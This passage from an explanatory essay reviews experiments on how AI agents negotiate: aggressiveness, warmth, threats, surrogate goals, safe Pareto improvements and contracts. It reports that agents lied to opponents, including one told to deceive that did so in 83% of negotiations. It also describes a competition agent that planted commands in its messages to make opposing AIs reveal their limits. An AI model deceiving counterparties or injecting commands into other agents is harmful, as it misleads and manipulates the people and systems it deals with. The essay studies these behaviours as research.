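| Told to seek more support from opponents | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |
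| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Prevented from negotiating | 12.3% |

The player told to negotiate aggressively won about 14 more games than the unchanged player. It closed 51.5% of its deals by accepting an opponent's first proposal, down from 68.5%, but still reached a deal in about 95% of its negotiations, as before. The other agents agreed so readily that asking for more carried almost no risk.

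Deception worked for a similar reason. The player told to deceive did so in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%, and kept somewhat fewer of its agreements. Its opponents could learn this only from the current game. Habitual lying would presumably hurt the liar more in a market where agents met repeatedly and kept records.

People also did well by being less generous. In 82 games, each with one human against three AI agents, the humans won 41.5% of the time, while AI agents in the same positions won 22%. The humans promised troops about 6 times for every 100 deals, compared with 38 times for the average agent.

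But a soft negotiating style did not stop the best model from winning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% of games from those positions, even though it accepted first proposals more readily than the humans or the average agent, promised more troops and kept more of its agreements. It also deceived its opponents in 31% of negotiations, so it was not simply nicer. Still, its record suggests that accommodating opponents does an agent less harm if it does so at the right times.

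Only the last row of the table involves a real incapacity. That player could neither start nor receive conversations, so it could not threaten, promise or hear what others wanted. Being out of reach nearly halved its chance of winning, although Schelling recommended it as a defence against extortion. Its opponents wanted its territory, which they could take without its cooperation, and they could still make agreements with one another. The experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from being unable to threaten. Most of it probably came from being unable to form alliances, since O'Neill and colleagues found that even an agent limited to one partner tended to do worse. That smaller drop could be due to chance.

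### Warmth and dominance in 180,000 negotiations

A much larger experiment suggests that pressing has a drawback when the other side is willing to walk away. For a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) analysed the resulting 180,098 negotiations in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. In the final round, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job.

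A language model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and an interest in what the other side needed. Dominance meant being firm or forceful in pursuing one's own interests. An agent's instructions could score high on both or low on both.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents reached more deals and earned more when failed talks were counted. In completed rental and job deals, though, warm agents earned less than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached one less often. In the price negotiations, where one side's gain was the other's loss, dominant agents earned more even when failed talks were counted.

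Demanding more raises an agent's average only if the larger share outweighs the lost deals. Suppose a friendly agent gets 50 out of 100 and reaches a deal nine times in ten, for an average of 45. A more demanding agent that gets 60 does better only if it reaches a deal more than 75% of the time. In the game that O'Neill and colleagues designed, aggressive players still reached deals 95% of the time, so pressing was easily worthwhile. Some of the MIT agents refused more readily, which made pressing riskier.

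These results are correlations, since nobody assigned warmth at random. People who think to make an agent friendly may also write better instructions in other ways. The agent that won overall planned carefully before making any offer and hid its reasoning from its opponents. It ranked near the top for both what it earned and how satisfied its opponents were.

Every agent in the competition could refuse a bad offer, and none could harm its opponent in any other way, so the competition did not test the effect of any incapacity. In Nash's terms, the disagreement point was fixed, and the agents competed only over how to divide the gains from a deal. The results still suggest that an agent unable to threaten could be friendly, hold out for a good price and do well.

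That may not be true against an opponent that makes threats. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. A credible threat, such as B's price war, puts its victim in that position.

In the competition, one of the agents that captured the most value inserted commands into its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. It then pushed them towards the worst terms they would accept. In Schelling's house sale, by contrast, the buyer gains by showing the seller a limit. Vulnerability to such commands could matter more than any lack of threats.

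### When the stronger agent wins

A bargainer can gain from aggressive offers even if opponents often reject them. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several leading language models and a set of purpose-built statistical agents played the same trading games. The statistical agents gained the most, even though the other players frequently rejected their aggressive offers. The language models traded conservatively and did about as well as the people. Presumably a rejected offer did little harm because the players would have other chances to trade, whereas a rejection in the MIT competition could end the negotiation.

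Results like this make it hard to separate an agent's style from its skill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for the company's employees, making 186 real deals worth just over $4,000. In a secret test, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented some people and Anthropic's smallest model represented others. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger model got $3.64 more on average for the same item. It sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38.

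The stronger model did not need threats to get a better price. When it sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60 and let competing buyers raise the price to $65. The weaker model asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. An observer who knew only the prices might conclude that the weaker model had been too gentle, when it may instead have been worse at judging how much buyers would pay for the ruby.

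In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for their owners. Anthropic replayed each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the agents' negotiating results more than the instructions did. If that holds elsewhere, a company worried about a harmless agent losing out might gain more by using a better model than by telling a weaker one to be tough.

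Yale University announced another large comparison in December 2026, an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The analysis may help to settle which models bargain best. But according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement named neither the models nor the winner, so it provides no evidence yet about restraint.

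### Pretending to be weak

An older experiment came closer to Schelling's idea that weakness can help. In 2024, researchers had language models play simple bargaining games, such as splitting $100 through a series of offers. Agents that pretended to be desperate improved their payoffs by about 20% against GPT-4, then one of the best models.

Standard bargaining theory would predict the opposite, because in Nash's model a desperate seller, who would suffer badly without a deal, should get a smaller share. Schelling's theory does not explain the result either, because pleading does not remove any of the seller's options. Anyone can claim to be desperate, so a calculating opponent should ignore the claim or take advantage of it. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 responded to the plea as a helpful assistant would and gave more to someone who seemed to need it.

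A plea of desperation can suggest that the agent badly needs a deal, which invites a tougher offer, or that it is unable to yield. The experiment did not separate these two effects. It also showed only that one model, now several generations old, responded to such pleas, so a company should not deploy an agent that depends on them.

### From restraint to real incapacity

These experiments could overstate what an agent loses by being unable to threaten, because telling a language model to be gentle may change much more than its use of threats. It may open with lower demands, accept worse offers or fail to defend itself, as GPT-5.2 did. Taking away an agent's authority to start a price war need not have these effects. The agent could still ask for more than half of the joint venture and turn down a poor offer. It could also make the gains that aggressive negotiators made in O'Neill and colleagues'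 game, since those came from asking for more.

These experiments could also understate what an agent loses by holding back, because the opponents could not bind themselves to carry out their threats. An agent that did well against them might do badly against an opponent whose threats were carried out automatically.

A verified incapacity would also change the rival's behaviour from the start. Payne's models had to infer over several turns whether GPT-5.2 would fight back. If a rival knew from the first turn that its opponent could not fight back, a rival seeking gain would attack sooner, while one arming only to defend itself could stop at once.

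A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Two copies of the same model could negotiate over the joint venture, with a program that carries out any threat an agent has registered. Both agents could register threats in some games, only one in others, and neither in the rest. The agent that could threaten would know exactly what the other could not do. If Nash's model is right, an agent that can't threaten should get 15 less on average when its rival can. If results varied from game to game with a standard deviation of 25, about 44 games of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

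The researchers should also include games in which the agent that cannot make threats also cannot give in to them, and its rival is told this. Refusing pays off only if the rival registers its threat in fewer than one game in six. How often it would do so depends on how language models treat an opponent that they know cannot give in. The games against GPT-5.2 don't show this because, as far as its opponents knew, it might back down.

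## Can an agent be protected from threats without being made helpless?

In the joint venture, company A gets 35 instead of 50 when only company B can threaten a price war. A could let its agent make threats too, but then failed talks would do more damage. The agent's designers could instead make it refuse to give in to threats, give B something harmless to threaten, or persuade both companies to accept rules that reduce the effect of threats.

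### Refusing every threat

A truck driver who can't open the cargo doors is safer from robbers, but he can't open them for a customer either. An agent with a policy of never giving in to threats keeps all its abilities. It can still pay suppliers and sign contracts, and it refuses only when someone backs a demand with a threat. Anyone who believes the agent will follow this policy expects a threat to fail, just as it would against an agent unable to comply, and so has no reason to make one.

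The agent has to distinguish threats from warnings. In Kalai and Kalai's example, the second hot-dog vendor is only giving a warning when he says he will go to the beach. If the first vendor's agent mistook it for a threat and refused to pay, the first vendor would earn $300 a day instead of $440.

B also has to believe that A's agent will refuse even when A is about to lose 40 by refusing. The agent can still comply, and A's directors can overrule it, so B may expect one of them to give in. In preliminary tests of language models, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, found that some models tended never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a rival vowing to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as much as to harmful ones.

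If B has already bound itself to the price war, the policy comes too late. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes how two AI systems could both commit too early. Because neither can immediately check what the other has done, each may lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource before learning that the other has done the same. Each could promise to back down if it discovered a clash, but a rival that knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding more.

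When refusal works, B gets 50 instead of 65, so B has a reason to commit itself before A adopts the policy. A design that did not reduce B's payoff would not give it that reason.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is an added goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about and towards something harmless. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, called the harmless target a "honeypot".

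In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice wants Bob to leave the local market, so she threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob's AI agent has to respond. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers. So Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

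Suppose the agent gives in to 40% of such threats. Bob's departure is worth $300 to Alice, and carrying out a threat costs her $100. Leaving costs Bob $400, and the advertisements would cost him $500. By threatening to advertise, Alice gains 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = $60 on average. She gains the same $60 by threatening to burn the money, so she loses nothing by switching. Bob's average loss falls from 0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 500 = $460 to 0.4 × 400 = $160, because burning the money costs him nothing.

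This works only if the agent cares equally about both threats. If it gave in to only 10% of threats to burn money, Alice would lose $60 on average by making such a threat, and she would go back to threatening to advertise. If it gave in to 70% of them, she would gain $180 on average, and people who had not thought Bob worth threatening might start threatening him.

Even if Bob's agent cares equally about advertising and burnt money, Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless threat of burning money. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising, but this could hurt him if Alice never noticed the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent slightly more willing to give in to the harmless threat, to compensate Alice for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about burnt money.

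Bob may also misjudge what each threat would cost Alice. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information as a main obstacle. If Alice owns the local newspaper and can run the advertisements for $20, she will threaten to run them rather than to burn $100. If the advertisements might get her sued, burning money is the cheaper threat, and she may make threats more often than before.

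A surrogate goal does not help the agent resist threats. In the joint venture, A's agent could treat B burning 10 as if it were the price war, which also costs B 10. B would still get 65 in a deal, but A would lose nothing if the talks failed. The table shows the averages if B carries out its threat in one in ten negotiations.

| What A's agent does | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Yields to threats | 27.5 | 57.5 |
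| Yields, but has a surrogate goal | 31.5 | 57.5 |
| Refuses every threat | 41 | 44 |

The surrogate goal improves A's outcome by 4 and leaves B no worse off. Refusal improves A's outcome more if B carries out its threat equally often in both cases, but B may not. If B carried out its threat more than about 21% of the time after a refusal, A would do better with the surrogate goal.

B also needs to know that A will not bargain more aggressively once the threats are harmless. A's directors might order the agent to demand more, since a breakdown would no longer hurt them. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks it may be important to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that the agent setting A's demands still treats burnt money as a real loss.

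### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal that Alice responds to is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. Single combat, in which two armies accept the result of a duel instead of fighting a battle, is an old practice that resembles one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022) with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions will choose to arm. If both countries then demand the desert, they go to war.

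The two parliaments trust their commissions' judgement but cannot predict what they will do. Each parliament can still order its commission to raise no army, on condition that the other does the same. Each also tells its commission to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as being as bad as war. Each commission then faces the same choice as before, so it should make the same decision. The following payoffs fit the story, with Aliceland's listed first.

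| What the commissions decide | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither parliament needs to know how likely each row is, because no row gets worse for either country.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main theorem extends this kind of comparison to any game by linking each outcome of the original game to one or more outcomes of the new one. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement exactly when the agents are certain to follow such links and no principal does worse in any linked outcome than in the original one.

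The links rest on two assumptions about the agents. First, agents never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such an action does not affect their other choices. This rules out staying unarmed in the original game. Second, once such actions are removed, agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The parliaments can therefore expect the same demands with or without armies.

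The second assumption is more doubtful. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that Schelling's work on *focal points* could count against it. A focal point is a solution that stands out for reasons the payoffs do not capture, such as a river that makes an obvious border. A commission that knows no soldiers will die might demand the desert more readily, whatever its instructions tell it to value. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters should be treated as extra information about the game, but their results do not cover games where such context matters.

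Some safe Pareto improvements require only one side to bind itself. Suppose two robots share a resource that the second controls. The first robot will always try to steal it, so the second wastes effort guarding it. If the first robot's owner visibly rules out theft, the second robot can stop guarding. But the robots must also choose between two projects, and their owners prefer different ones. Ruling out theft would change the first robot's payoffs from the projects, which might tilt the choice against one of the owners. So the first owner also tells the robot to value the projects as it did before, which preserves its bargaining position even though it can no longer steal.

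If only one owner can make commitments, it might prefer to commit to whatever benefits it most. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that others may retaliate against unfair commitments, as people do in experiments when they reject insultingly low offers. A player who expects to meet others again may also want a reputation for resisting coercion, but would benefit from being known to accept safe Pareto improvements.

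### Would each side agree?

A principal may worry that joining such a scheme will make its rival more aggressive, or the two sides may want different safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) studied these problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, for agents that can read each other's programs. In their solution, *renegotiation*, each program first bargains as it would have anyway. If the result is wasteful, they move to an outcome that is better for both, provided both programs allow the move.

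The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both keep their demands, but if the demands clash, each tries to take control without using a doomsday device, so the conflict remains but is less destructive.

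DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each agent prefers to allow renegotiation, and neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. Suppose two companies are dividing 100, and each loses 50 if their demands clash. A company that conceded everything would get zero, so renegotiation guarantees each at least zero instead of a possible loss of 50.

They do not guarantee a fair split, because a better fallback could encourage a party to demand more. If A offered to settle every clash by giving B 40, B could demand 90 and still get at least 40. B gains nothing by provoking a clash if it can get no more from one than from conceding everything.

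The result assumes that the agents commit without seeing each other's choices, expect no punishment for offering a fallback, and can verify how the other program would have responded to different programs. Most methods of inspecting an AI agent can't show how it would have responded. The Center on Long-Term Risk also reports that one of the paper's algorithms invites exploitation because it offers the fallback unconditionally. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but the researchers have not yet confirmed it.

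Renegotiation and surrogate goals leave each side's demands unchanged, so they do not recover the 15 that A loses to B's threat. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that payments between the players can do more for the weaker side. In their version of Chicken, the second driver can concede outright as well as dare or swerve. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing, and the second driver would never choose it because swerving is always better for him. But the drivers can agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let a binding contract turn their choices into actions and payments.

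| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first driver dares, the second concedes and the first gives him 3 out of the 8. If both dare, a lottery decides whether they crash, which happens five times in twelve, or both swerve. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers should choose as before. A driver who can only swerve now gets 3 instead of 1 against one who always dares.

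Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players pay each other and, in randomly generated games, found safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods had. They also showed that the players could sell an outsider a bet on the result and share the proceeds. Such improvements exist in nearly every game except those where one side's gain is always the other's loss, but somebody has to enforce the payments.

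### Teaching language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt Bob's surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would cost it. The model had to give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat. A model that gave in to the threat of rumours 8 times out of 20 should give in to the threat of burning money just as often.

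They compared four methods. The first was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, which taught the model to answer the harmless threat as it would the ordinary one.

The third method used *scaffolding*, a program that calls the model several times. In the first call, the model checks whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the message as an ordinary threat in the second call. In the third, it chooses a response based only on the rewritten version. This separation matters because the model may be less likely to give in if the original message shows that its user is in no danger. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

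The researchers also checked whether the surrogate goal affected other decisions. In 1,216 scenarios without surrogate threats, the model could act to stop money from burning. Bob would not want his agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes as a protest.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Approximate change in other decisions about burning money |
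|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5% if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10% if not |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three-step scaffolding, with or without fine-tuned rewriting | Close behind fine-tuning | 1–5%, depending on the model |

Scaffolding and fine-tuning also had little or no effect on the models' scores on general ability tests. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it did not affect GPT-4. Overall, the researchers favoured scaffolding because it had the fewest side effects.

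The models were old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years earlier, and their other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the scaffolding produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models would presumably follow a simple prompt better, so the gap between the methods may have narrowed.

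The experiment shows that an agent can treat the two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless one, because no one played the part of Alice. Scaffolding might make the agent's behavior easier to believe, since a threatener who could inspect the program would see that the final call never receives the harmless version. But an AI threatener would also have to understand why switching would not leave it worse off, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

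### Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

Under Kalai and Kalai's theory, bargainers gain by inventing nastier threats. To avoid this, a researcher writing as Diffractor proposes a different disagreement point in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. It assumes that if talks failed, each side would do what it actually wanted to do, given what the other side was doing. The two sides could also coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, provided neither would gain by ignoring it. They would still divide the gains from a deal equally.

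In the joint venture, B would not want to start a price war, so the disagreement point is zero for both companies and each gets 50. The second hot-dog vendor still gets his $240, because he really would go to the beach if there were no deal. The rule therefore removes the reward for threats without affecting warnings. A policy of refusing threats can do the same only if the agent can tell threats from warnings.

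Diffractor presents this as a partial answer. In Chicken, either driver could dare while the other swerves, and neither would then want to switch, so the rule does not determine which fallback to use. With more than two players, it is also unclear whether to count those outside a coalition as one opponent or several.

A commenter objected that agents could gain by changing their preferences before the talks. If B built an agent that enjoyed price wars, that agent would prefer to start one, so a price war would count as a fallback. The commenter suggested basing the disagreement point on what happens when real negotiations fail, but noted that this is hard to observe when the parties usually agree.

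An agent that cannot threaten would gain more from the rule than from a surrogate goal, but B has to accept the rule. B gets 65 by threatening and only 50 under the rule. If B has already bound itself to start a price war, A cannot prevent the war by declaring that it does not count. Unless someone outside the talks enforces the rule, A must again refuse threats and hope B believes it will.

### Contracts and mediators

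Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of helping selfish AI agents cooperate in *CoopEval*. They told each of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise its own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games.

In some versions, the agents could sign a contract that required payments for certain actions. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. If a contract makes every defector pay the other player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

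In other versions, agents could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. For example, the mediator might cooperate on behalf of all the agents if they all used it, but defect on behalf of those who used it if any did not. Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain from full cooperation |
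|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a long record of past play | 23% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. Cooperation rose to about 99% or more with repeated play, mediators and contracts, but fell to 2% without any arrangement. A contract or mediator could therefore protect a cooperative agent even if its partners don't believe it is tough, as long as they trust whoever enforces the arrangement.

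Contracts benefited some models more than others. Because contracts can transfer money, a model can earn more than it would under full cooperation. Gemini without written reasoning averaged 114% of its full-cooperation earnings, while Claude averaged 56%. The researchers thought Claude was sometimes too nice. An agent that cannot threaten still has to read a contract's terms carefully.

None of the four games included a threat like B's, and in each, every player could gain by moving from mutual defection to cooperation. B would lose 15 by signing a contract that penalised it for starting a price war. It might sign if A could start one too, since both would then lose less when talks failed. It might also sign if it had to decide before knowing which company would be able to threaten. Otherwise a court, a regulator or the operator of the marketplace would have to impose the penalty.
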